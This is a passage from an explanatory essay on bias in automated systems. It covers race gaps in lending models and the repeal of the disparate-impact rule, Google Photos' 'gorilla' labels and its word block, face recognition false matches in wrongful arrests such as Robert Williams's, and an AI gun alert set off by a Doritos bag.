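An American lender would not normally give a model an applicant's race, but it might include a name. In slides for the same paper, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) report that when only the name suggested race, the gaps shrank to 1.3 percentage points in approvals and 0.10 points in interest rates. When the only clue was a city with many or few Black residents, there was no clear difference in approvals and a gap of 0.06 points in rates. These figures are more realistic than the ones people tend to quote, and much smaller. The researchers tried the added sentence on applications that stated race outright, so its effect on these subtler gaps is less certain.

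Bowen and colleagues also argue that the higher rates made no business sense, because Black and white borrowers fell behind on their payments about equally often. The evidence for this is thin, because the estimated difference in their sample of 1,000 loans was 1.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Since only about 10 percent of borrowers fell behind, the data are compatible with a large difference in either direction.

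The researchers found similar patterns in eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but all eight are now old, and the size of the disparity may be different in current models. Other researchers have confirmed the disparity by testing models on financially identical applications. They are less optimistic about the remedy, and warn lenders not to rely only on instructing the model when the cause lies in its internal processing.

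### Evidence that automation can widen access

The usual alternative to a lending model is a person, who can also be unfair. Massachusetts objected to Earnest's models and also to the discretion its underwriters had. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* reports gaps in access to mortgages between minority and otherwise identical white borrowers, even when they had the same bank and loan officer. Where lenders used automated underwriting, the gaps in access were smaller, though the gaps in cost were slightly larger. This is a correlation, and lenders that automate may differ from the rest in other ways.

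Racial bias may have a fairly small effect on mortgage decisions. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, finds that minority applicants have lower credit scores and more debt on average, and that recorded risk factors like these explain most of the gap in refusal rates between minority and white applicants. A gap of one or two percentage points remains, and risk factors missing from the data explain at least part of it.

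This is good evidence against widespread deliberate discrimination in recent mortgage lending. It is consistent with Blattner and Nelson's findings, because an analysis that treats the credit score as a fair summary of risk cannot detect that the score is less accurate for some people. The Apple Card investigation had the same limitation.

If thin files are the main problem, new data should help more than new algorithms. One promising source is cash-flow data, the record of money going in and out of a bank account. If Ines has paid rent on time for ten years, her bank statements would show it even if her credit file does not. Simpa's project went further and predicted repayment from an application form alone. But new data do not always help, as Goldman found with its customers' purchases of Apple devices. Bank statements can also contain proxies, such as donations to a church or money sent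 to family abroad. A lender can find out whether new data help only by testing them on each group's repayments.

### The law on unequal effects

American lenders now have less legal reason to run such tests. From 1977, the federal rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 recognised an "effects test", which meant a practice with a disparate impact could be unlawful unless the lender could justify it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's new rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), ended the effects test on 21 July 2026.

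The bureau's main reason is the wording of the credit law. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, and explained that antidiscrimination laws cover it when their text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to motives. The credit law makes it illegal to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and other characteristics. The bureau argues that this wording is about motives, and that the earlier rules relied on congressional committee reports rather than the text Congress enacted.

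Opponents reply that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under other laws with similar wording. They also cite a 1976 Senate report, written when Congress expanded the law, which says that courts and agencies may look at the effects of a lender's practices. The bureau has a reasonable case on the text, though the history favors its opponents. The Court has never decided the question for credit.

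The two sides also disagree about the consequences. The bureau worries that lenders will take race into account to avoid liability, and will avoid innovations whose effects on each group they cannot predict. The first worry has some basis, since a lender can equalise results by setting a different threshold for each group. But a lender can also drop an input such as the cohort default rate, and doing so treats no one differently because of race.

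One industry commenter argued that lenders already have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy people, but this is true only of people whose creditworthiness lenders can see. In the example above, the bank has a sound commercial reason to refuse Ines even though she is creditworthy.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, and many of the critics argued that the effects test matters more as lenders adopt AI. They have a point, because a complex model can produce unequal results without anyone intending or noticing them. A ban on intentional discrimination doesn't cover a lender who never checks for such results, though it covers one who deliberately picks a proxy for race.

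The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) and three other organisations sued in May to overturn the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the judge to suspend it during the case, and that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. It expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court, where it thinks the bureau may well win. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed a second suit in October, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026) reports that the bureau has closed every examination and investigation that relied on disparate impact.

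The change would make a case like the one against Earnest harder to bring, but not impossible. Massachusetts argued that using the cohort default rate broke the federal credit law and, separately, that it was an unfair practice under the state's consumer protection law. The second argument does not depend on the bureau's rule. Mortgage applicants may still be able to bring claims under the Fair Housing Act.

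Illinois has written a disparate-impact standard for credit decisions into state law, as Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) notes. The statute gives lenders there a legal reason to check their models for unequal effects even if the federal rule survives.

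## Google Photos and the labelling of Black people as gorillas

Lenders judge people with thin credit files less accurately because they have less information about them. Two former Google employees have given a similar explanation for an error in the company's photo app, which in 2015 labelled pictures of two Black friends as gorillas. Google responded by stopping the app from using the label, and had still not restored it eight years later.

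Google launched Google Photos in May 2015. The app grouped users' pictures by content and let people search for things like dogs or lakes. At the end of June, Jacky Alciné, a Brooklyn programmer of Haitian descent, posted a screenshot on Twitter. It showed pictures of him and a Black female friend under the heading "Gorillas", according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. In a second tweet, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, he wrote that the app did this only with photos he had with her. Racists have long compared Black people to apes, and in WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla*, Alciné traced the insult back to slavery.

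Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, replied within about two hours and asked to examine the data in Alciné's account. Google removed the label the next day and apologised. It also promised longer-term work on recognising dark-skinned faces and on words to be careful about in photos of people, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). Zunger said the app had also labelled people of all races as dogs, according to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015). Google gave no figures, and nobody outside the company knows whether the app mistook Black people for animals more often than it did other people.

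Flickr, Yahoo's photo site, had made similar errors a few weeks earlier. CNNMoney (2015) reported that Flickr had tagged a Black man as "ape" and "animal", and a white woman in face paint with the same words. CNNMoney concluded that the software was not taking skin colour into account, but one photo is weak evidence for that. Flickr also tagged pictures of concentration camps as "sport" and "jungle gym".

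Facebook made a similar error in 2021. Viewers of a British newspaper's video of Black men saw an automated prompt that read "Keep seeing videos about Primates?" (Michigan Public, 2021).

### How a classifier picks a label

An image classifier is usually a neural network that turns the pixels of a picture into one score for each label on a fixed list. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the score for label $k$, its probability is

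$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a hypothetical classifier with three labels scores a photo of a person 2.3 for "gorilla", 2.0 for "person" and 0 for "dog". These scores correspond to probabilities of 54, 40 and 5 percent, so a program that shows the most probable label shows "gorilla". The program does not flag that the top two probabilities are close, or that this error is worse than others.

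The probabilities always add up to one, even if the right label is missing from the list. If the builder had left out "person", the classifier would give "gorilla" a probability of 91 percent for the same photo. The probability would be much higher only because the correct label was missing.

Photo services often attach several labels to a picture and hide the doubtful ones. WTOP News' *Data Doctors* (2026) describes Google Photos search this way, showing only pictures above a confidence threshold. This is a columnist's account, and Google has not published the threshold or said whether it varies by label.

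The usual loss function for training such a network is cross-entropy, which for each picture is

$$L = -\ln p_{true}$$

where $p_{true}$ is the probability given to the correct label. For the photo above the loss is $-\ln 0.40$, or about 0.91. It would still be 0.91 if "dog" had received the 54 percent and "gorilla" the 5, because the formula ignores how the wrong labels share what is left. A network trained this way learns that a mistake is bad, but not that one mistake is much worse than another.

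### Known and inferred causes

The best evidence about the cause is in The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). Two former employees who had worked on the technology said that Google had put too few photos of Black people in its training data, and that it missed the problem because it had not asked enough employees to test the feature before launch. Their accounts are anonymous and were given years after the event, but they fit with a Google spokesman's statement that the company had since improved its technology partly by "diversifying our image datasets".

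When a group appears in few training photos, its errors add little to the total, so a model trained to minimise total errors can do badly on that group. Suppose a training set has 10,000 photos of people, of whom 600 have dark skin. One version of the model mislabels 1 percent of the light-skinned people and 10 percent of the dark-skinned people, which makes 94 + 60 = 154 errors. Another mislabels 2 percent of each group and makes 200 errors. Training that minimises total errors will select the first version, although its error rate for dark-skinned people is five times as high. If half the photos showed dark-skinned people, the first version would make 550 errors and training would select the second.

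Google has not disclosed the loss function it used, but cross-entropy and similar loss functions were standard, so it is reasonable to assume that training treated labelling Black people as gorillas like any other error. A missing label is a less likely cause, since the app could label people. That is more of a danger in models built on data from the ImageNet challenge, the best-known image recognition contest. Only three of its 1,000 categories are for people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), yet people appear in many of the other pictures.

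Some accounts claim more than the evidence supports. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, for example, states that the data taught the system to treat skin tone as a sign of species. That may be part of the explanation, but Alciné, who is also Black, reported the label only on photos he had with his friend. Lighting, pose or background may also have mattered. Google looked at his account and could have found the cause, but it never published an analysis.

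### Where labels for people come from

ImageNet is also the best public example of how a list of labels is made. The full collection has 14 million images in about 22,000 categories, and many vision models have been trained on it. Its builders took English nouns from WordNet, a language database begun in 1985, and ran each one through image search engines. They then paid online workers to confirm that each picture matched its word. The process did not require anyone to consider whether a word was a reasonable thing to call a stranger.

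Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, audited the 2,832 categories for people. Twelve graduate students marked 1,593 of them unsafe. Of these, 438 were offensive in any context and 1,155 could offend if misapplied (The Art Newspaper, 2019). The researchers then asked online workers to rate how easily they could picture the other 1,239 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 158 scored 4 or more. Many of the rest, such as "philanthropist", name something that no photo can show.

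The Art Newspaper blamed the prejudices of the low-paid workers. The offensive words came from WordNet, not the workers, but the workers did accept weak matches between words and pictures, because people tend to say yes when asked whether a picture shows a given thing.

The pictures were also skewed. Across 139 categories that were both safe and easy to picture, an average of only 6.2 percent of the skin colour labels were "dark", but the share was 66.4 percent for "rapper" and 34.5 percent for "basketball player". The category "Bahamian" consisted mostly of people in traditional costume, because search engines return the most distinctive pictures for a word.

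A model can learn such stereotypes and still score well. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 of the categories, and it was right 53 percent of the time even on those that people found hard to picture, compared with less than 1 percent for random guessing. It was right 89 percent of the time on "ancient", meaning a person of ancient times, which was one of its easiest categories because many of the pictures showed old artefacts and no person. In AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, which covered a later labelling case, a Google spokesperson likewise said that an accurate model may learn or even amplify biases in its data.

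By 2021, ImageNet had removed 2,702 of its 2,832 categories for people (ImageNet, 2021). This was sensible, but it would not have prevented what happened to Alciné. "Gorilla" and "jungle gym" are acceptable labels for an animal and a piece of playground equipment, so an audit of the words for people would not have covered them. Each word does harm only when it is applied to a particular kind of picture, so a builder has to consider the word and the picture together to catch the problem.

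### A table of costs

One way to do so is to assign a number to the harm each mistake does. The numbers below are invented, and one unit is the annoyance of finding a photo the app has left unlabelled.

| | The photo shows a gorilla | The photo shows a person |
|---|---|---|
| App shows "gorilla" | 0 | 1,000 |
| App shows "person" | 5 | 0 |
| App shows no label | 1 | 1 |

Say the classifier puts "gorilla" at 95 percent and "person" at 5. An app that aims only for accuracy shows "gorilla", since it will be right 19 times out of 20. The expected costs point elsewhere:

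- "gorilla": 0.05 × 1,000 = 50
- "person": 0.95 × 5 = 4.75
- no label: 1

The app should therefore show nothing and let the user type a caption, which is a form of the reject option. With these penalties, "gorilla" is worth showing only when its probability is above 99.9 percent. If mislabelling a dog as a horse has a penalty of just 2, "horse" is worth showing above 50 percent. The reasoning is the same as for the threshold on Ines's loan, except that each pair of labels can have its own threshold.

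A list of 1,000 labels allows 999,000 confusions, and nobody will rate the harm of each one by hand. A developer would have to start from a short list of combinations known to be degrading, which is roughly what Google's promise about "words to be careful about" implied. Flickr's mistagging of concentration camp photos suggests how easily such a list can miss something.

The method also depends on accurate probabilities. A network that has seen few Black faces may assign "gorilla" a probability of 99.99 percent for a photo of a Black woman, and the rule would then show the label. No one has published the probability for Alciné's photos. To be reasonably sure that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the labels above the threshold are wrong, a tester would need to check about 3,000 of them and find no errors. The photos would also have to resemble those that users upload and include many Black people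 in ordinary settings.

### Removing the word

Google chose the much blunter rule of showing no label, whatever the classifier's confidence. Two news organisations later tested the rule from outside the company.

For WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), reporters searched a collection of 40,000 images that included many animals. Google Photos found pandas and poodles but returned "no results" for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". Google confirmed that it was blocking those four words. Searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" worked. The reporters also uploaded 20 photos of chimps and gorillas, and could find some of them by searching for "forest", "jungle" or "zoo".

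The New York Times used only 44 images but compared apps from four companies. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, though the collection included all of them. Google had apparently widened the block since 2018. Apple's app behaved much the same, returning a result for "gorilla" only when the word was in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Both apps could find lemurs. Microsoft's OneDrive found no animals, and Amazon's app returned a mix of primates for "gorilla".

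These tests are good evidence of a block, and Google admitted to it. They can't show whether the classifier behind the block still confuses Black people with apes, because the block hides any such mistake. When the Times showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a tool for searching the web with a photo, Lens didn't name the animal but displayed other pictures of gorillas. The technology could evidently recognise a gorilla, but this is little evidence of how often it would mistake a person for one.

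The block was right as an emergency measure. It took a day and reliably prevented the worst insult. Google told the Times that the benefit of labelling apes and monkeys "does not outweigh the risk of harm", which is in effect a way of filling in the cost table. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label "at least for a while", since few people need it. With the invented figures above, blocking the label is better than using it unless fewer than about 1 in 1,000 "gorilla" labels are applied to people. Most users lose only some zoo pictures from their search results, but someone who photographs primates for a living loses more.

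Blocking a word is a poor permanent repair, though, because it does not change the scores, and the next label takes its place. In the three-label example, that label is "person", at 88 percent. With a longer list it might have been "chimpanzee" or "monkey", which is probably why Google blocked those too. Some words are also too useful to block, such as "dog", which customers need for finding pictures of their pets. PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025) describes a search for "Dog" in Apple's app that returned a picture of the writer's Black grandmother.

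Blocking also removes a source of correction, since users can't report mistakes they never see. The Times reported that Google did work on the technology behind the scenes, so critics go too far when they write, as they often do, that Google blocked the word instead of fixing the model. But the underlying weakness appeared again years later, when a home security camera from Google's Nest brand mistook some Black people for animals, according to a person who worked at Google at the time. Staff found the error in internal testing and fixed it before the feature reached customers, so the kind of testing that the former employees said was lacking in 2015 can catch such errors.

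Flickr also responded by removing some tags from its vocabulary, according to Privacy International's *Image recognition software fails at automated tagging*. Facebook switched off its whole topic recommendation feature while it looked for the cause, according to Inquirer's *Facebook mistakenly labels black men 'primates'*. Users lost more than they would have if Facebook had removed one word, but switching off the feature also prevented insulting recommendations that Facebook had not thought of.

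Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of Google Photos since 2023, so it is unclear whether the block on primates is still in place. The app now has more than 1.5 billion monthly users and a search tool, Ask Photos, based on Google's Gemini models. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reports complaints that Ask Photos has trouble finding pictures of a monkey at the zoo. The cause could be the old block or poor search. Google seems to block other words too. In August, Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) described a user who got no results for "cannabis" or "marijuana", even in the classic search, but found the pictures by typing "hemp".

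### Errors of perception in current models

Vision models have improved greatly since 2015, which makes their remaining mistakes even harder to see in an average score. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every repeated try.

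On the exam, 73 percent of wrong answers were failures of visual perception. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with questions about text or symbols, presumably because reasoning can't recover a detail the model misread at the start. The exam overstates how often models fail in ordinary use, since its writers kept only questions that at least one of five models had answered wrongly. It also did not test for degrading labels. Researchers have measured how errors in face analysis vary with skin colour and sex, but no photo service appears to have published comparable figures for its labels.

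Small error rates matter more at the scale of Google Photos. If each of its 1.5 billion users added one picture of a person a day, and the app gave a degrading label to one in 100 million of those pictures, it would produce 15 such labels every day. An ordinary accuracy test would almost certainly miss an error that rare.

*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found that models mostly repeat their mistakes about the objects in a picture, so asking the same model again is a weak check. In a test of pointing to the right place on a screen, comparing two answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 flagged only 4 of its 23 errors, while comparing its answer with one from another company's model flagged 14. A photo app could withhold a label when different models disagree.

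But different models often fail for the same reason. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted by cause 8,573 wrong answers that models gave to questions about pictures. In 20 percent of them, the model had misidentified an object, a person or a person's role. On questions that at least five models got wrong, typically 80 percent of those models had made the same kind of mistake. If developers trained two models on too few photos of Black people, the second might well give the same offensive label as the first.

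## Face matches, a false weapon alert and the police

Critics often cite studies of how errors in face analysis vary with skin colour to explain why police have arrested the wrong person after a face match. The link is looser than it seems, because face software does three different jobs:

- Classification: the software guesses something about a face, such as the person's sex, without trying to work out who it is.
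- Verification: it compares two photos and decides whether they show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner.
- Identification: it compares one photo with every photo in a database, as when police search for a suspect.

### Guessing a person's sex

The best-known study, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ classified faces by sex. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 and 86.2 percent of two standard sets of test photos, so the researchers built their own set of 1,270 photos of politicians from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The table gives the share of faces whose sex each product got wrong.

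| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Darker-skinned women, later in 2018 | 1.5% | 4.1% | 17.0% |

Every product did worst on darker-skinned women. Microsoft's overall error rate was only about 6 percent, so a buyer who saw only that figure would have missed the problem.

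The last row comes from a retest in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini. All three companies in the first study had released new versions within months, and their errors for darker-skinned women had fallen sharply. Amazon's product, which the first study had not covered, misclassified 31 percent of darker-skinned women. The difference suggests that public criticism contributed a lot to the improvement.

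In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, IBM researchers Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) digitally altered the skin tone of photos and concluded that skin type did not drive the accuracy gap. They also cropped out the hair and found that hair length did not drive it either. But lip and eye makeup strongly predicted a "female" label.

Misclassifying a person's sex can humiliate them, but it does not give police a suspect. Such errors are also a poor guide to which photos will cause a false match. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) found that photos with the wrong sex label were, if anything, less likely than others to match a stranger's photo.

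### Comparing two photographs

Michael King, a biometrics researcher at the Florida Institute of Technology, wrote *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023) for a man suing Detroit. In it, he explains that face recognition software reduces each face to a template, a mathematical description of its features, and computes a similarity score for two templates. If the score reaches a threshold, the software reports a match. A match is false if the photos show two different people.

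Each face recognition algorithm scores matches on its own scale, so a score of 85 percent does not mean an 85 percent chance that the photos show the same person.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, runs the main independent tests of face recognition. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) examined 189 algorithms and found that most performed differently for different groups. False matches were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. False match rates could vary by a factor of 100 between countries.

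The industry prefers to cite absolute rates. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, pointed out that only 4 of 116 algorithms tested on American mugshots had a false match rate above 1 percent for any group. Both sides can be right, since one group's rate can be 100 times another's and still be low. But a 1 percent rate is reassuring only if the software compares two photos. At that rate, searching for one face in a database of 49 million would produce 490,000 false matches.

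The algorithms have kept improving. In *Face Quality As a Gate for Launching Forensic Searches* (2023), King quotes a later NIST report in which the best ones, searching a database of 12 million people, fail to rank the right person first only about 0.1 percent of the time. That figure assumes a good portrait and a person whose photo is in the database, and police often have neither. The 2019 study did not use surveillance images, so its results probably overstate how well the software performs in criminal investigations.

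### Why a large database contains a lookalike

Suppose two photos of different people match with probability $f$, and police search a database of $N$ photos, none of which shows the culprit. If the comparisons are independent, the expected number of false matches is $Nf$, and the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-f)^N \approx 1-e^{-Nf}$$

Michigan's police database had about 49 million images when Detroit police used it in 2019.

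| False match rate per comparison | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 49 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 4.9 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.49 | 39% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.049 | 5% |

A phone with a false match rate of 1 in 1 million would almost never unlock for a stranger who tried it once. But if Michigan's police used the same software to search their database, a search would return dozens of innocent people. Real comparisons are not independent, and false matches are more common between people of the same sex, age and ethnicity, but the number of false matches still grows roughly with the size of the database.

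The culprit may be in the database. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that he is and, if so, an 80 percent chance that the software will find him from a poor image. Each search then produces an average of 0.56 true matches and, at a false match rate of 1 in 10 million, 4.9 false ones. If police pick one match at random, they will be right about 10 percent of the time (0.56 out of 5.46). These inputs are invented, but Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, estimated that the technology, used alone, would misidentify people about 96 percent of the time.

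A stricter threshold would reduce false matches but miss more culprits. Some systems have no threshold and return a fixed number of candidates, however weak the resemblance.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The cameras filmed him from above, in poor light, with a baseball cap shading his face. In March 2019 Detroit police asked the Michigan State Police to run a facial recognition search. An analyst there chose one of three stills, cropped it and ran it through two algorithms.

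Each algorithm returned 243 candidates, and it always returned either that number or none. A third search, in an FBI system, found nobody. Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in a Detroit suburb, was ninth on one list and absent from the other. The photo that matched came from an expired driving licence. His current licence photo was also in the database, but neither algorithm returned it.

Several people could have stopped the case from going further. The table draws on King and on the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other lawyers filed for Williams. The complaint is his side's account, and Detroit later settled without admitting liability.

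| Who | What they checked | Why it did not stop the arrest |
|---|---|---|
| State police analyst | The still against Williams's old photo | She rated the still "poor" and could not make out the hairline, ears, eyebrows or jaw, but picked him anyway |
| State police supervisor | The analyst's choice | The approval came four minutes after the request |
| Detroit intelligence unit | Nothing | Staff passed the name to the detective without comparing the photos |
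| Shinola's security contractor | A line-up of six photos | She had never seen the thief, only the same video, and police had told her about the match |
| Police sergeant | The request for a warrant | He did mainly administrative work and had no experience of investigations |
| Prosecutor and magistrate | The request for a warrant | The detective did not mention the poor image or that the contractor was not an eyewitness |

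The state police had printed a warning on their report that it was only an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest. The detective called the result a "hit" in the warrant request.

On 9 January 2020 police arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters. He spent about 30 hours in jail. When officers finally compared him with the pictures, one said, "I guess the computer got it wrong", according to Criminal Legal News. Prosecutors later dropped the charge.

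The remark puts too much blame on the computer, which had ranked eight other people above him. The match was also only the start of the problem, because everyone who reviewed it relied on the same blurry video or on someone else's opinion of it. Better evidence was available. A salesperson had talked to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but Shinola did not want its employees to have to appear in court. Police had linked a licence plate to the thief, and it had no connection to Williams. He was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, but nobody checked where he had been.

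Even a real eyewitness might not have cleared him. Line-ups work best when police suspect someone for reasons other than appearance. Face recognition software selects people because they look like the culprit, so a witness is quite likely to choose them even if they are innocent.

For example, suppose a match has a 10 percent chance of being right and a witness picks the true culprit from a line-up 60 percent of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect only 8 percent of the time, an identification raises the chance of guilt from 10 to 45 percent. But if the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 40 percent of the time, it raises the chance only to 14 percent. A detective who misses this difference will think the line-up has confirmed the match.

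### The rules Detroit accepted

The city paid Williams $300,000, as White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The more important part of the settlement is a set of new police rules, which appear in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024):

- Police may search for a face only in cases of serious violent crime or first-degree home invasion. Shoplifting does not qualify.
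- They may not make an arrest or request a warrant on the basis of a face match plus a line-up. They need additional, independent evidence.
- They may not hold a photo line-up until they have such evidence, and the witness must have seen the suspect in person.
- The officer showing the photos must not know who the suspect is, and must show them one at a time. Nobody may tell the witness about the match.
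- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead. Two commanding officers must approve any arrest or warrant request that follows.
- The report on the match must state how many other photos of the same person are in the database, and when each was taken.

The last rule would have drawn attention to Williams's current licence photo. The department also had to audit its cases back to 2017 and tell prosecutors about any arrest or warrant that was based only on a match, or only on a match and a line-up. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

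The demand for independent evidence probably matters more than the extra signatures, because three people who look at the same pair of photos can easily make the same mistake. After Williams's arrest, Detroit had already adopted a policy that required three sign-offs, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Its officers still arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false match in February 2023.

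Detroit's police chief called the new policy a national model, according to Detroit Metro Times. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) also describes the policy's rules as the best in the nation, though the ACLU would still prefer that police not use the technology at all.

### Later arrests and the case for the technology

US police had made at least 16 known wrongful arrests after false face matches by September 2026, according to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. In April, Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* had listed 14, most of them arrests of Black people. In at least seven of the 14, police had shown a witness a line-up that included the match.

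One of the 14 was Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. In spring 2025 a woman used fake identity cards to steal from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police ran the photo from one of the cards through Clearview AI, a commercial search engine for faces, and it returned a picture of Lipps from social media. US marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July while she was babysitting. She spent more than five months in custody, until her lawyer produced bank records showing she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December.

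Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026) reports that Fargo's police mistakenly believed the software had also searched the banks' security footage, when it had searched only the photo on the fake card. The police chief at the time later pointed out that the person pictured on a fake card did not necessarily use it. A more accurate algorithm can't prevent that kind of error, because if the thief had put Lipps's own picture on the card, the software would have identified her correctly and the police would still have arrested the wrong person.

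The human check worked in one police department and failed in another. Police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match but declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, according to Lipps's lawsuit. Fargo denies that its detective relied on the match alone or broke the law. But it has admitted in court papers that it had no written policy on face recognition and did not train its officers in it, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*.

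Police generally agree that a match is only a lead. T.K. Waters, the sheriff in Jacksonville, Florida, said he would probably kick out of his office any officer who offered a match as grounds for arrest. But Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) describes how his own investigators got an "85 percent match" to Jalil Richardson, who lived 400 miles away and whose time cards showed he was at work during the crime. The sheriff's office said it was wrong to assume that the match had decided the matter, but the only other step anyone has identified was a photo line-up for the victim and his brother.

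The case for face recognition is that it can give police a lead when they have only a picture. The best figures come from a Washington Post investigation summarised by the AI Incident Database. Miami police ran 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024, which contributed to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions. That is about seven arrests and two convictions per 100 searches, which is useful if police would not otherwise have solved those cases. The figures do not show how many cases police would have solved anyway, or how many of the people arrested were innocent.

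The true number of wrongful arrests is unknown, because most defendants never learn that police used the software. In Miami, police told fewer than 7 percent of them. The 16 known cases may be very few compared with the number of searches police run. King, who testified for Williams, does not oppose police use of face recognition, but he wants stronger safeguards on the images police search with in low-level crimes. That seems reasonable, since a poor image is a warning sign that police can see before they search.

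Courts are starting to impose limits too. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective who allegedly relied on a face match alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective's department already had a policy against treating a match as an identification.

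### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating a bag of Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. A detection system mistook the bag for a gun, and minutes after he finished eating, police officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to the ground and handcuffed him.

The system, made by Omnilert, searches images from 7,000 school cameras for people and the objects near them. The Baltimore Banner reports that the school district has a three-year, $2.6 million contract with the company. Alerts go to principals and safety assistants in the building and to security staff in the district's central office.

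District records, summarised in Particle News' *Baltimore County orders retraining after AI gun alert misreads Doritos*, give the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert flags a possible gun |
| By 7:06 | Safety staff review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports a possible gun |
| About 7:23 | Police arrive |

Security staff, who were meant to catch false alarms, found within two minutes that there was no gun and cancelled the alert. But the principal, Kate Smith, did not realise they had cancelled it, according to TheHub.news' *AI Mistake Turns Snack Break Into Trauma for Baltimore Student*. She reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called for help. Police arrived about 17 minutes after the security staff had ruled out a gun.

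In Williams's case in Detroit, one reviewer after another approved a bad match. The reviewers at Kenwood reached the right answer, but one of the people who had received the alert didn't know that, and she could call armed police.

Omnilert and the school district both said the technology had worked as intended. Omnilert blamed the mistake partly on the lighting and declined to release the image, so outsiders can't judge how much the bag looked like a gun.

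Their claim is defensible if the system is only meant to send suspicious images to a person. People could die if the software misses a gun, so it should raise an alert even when a gun is very unlikely. If missing a gun is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula used for Ines's loan sets the threshold at a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Most alerts would then be false. With 7,000 cameras, even one false alert per camera every ten years would mean about two a day across the district.

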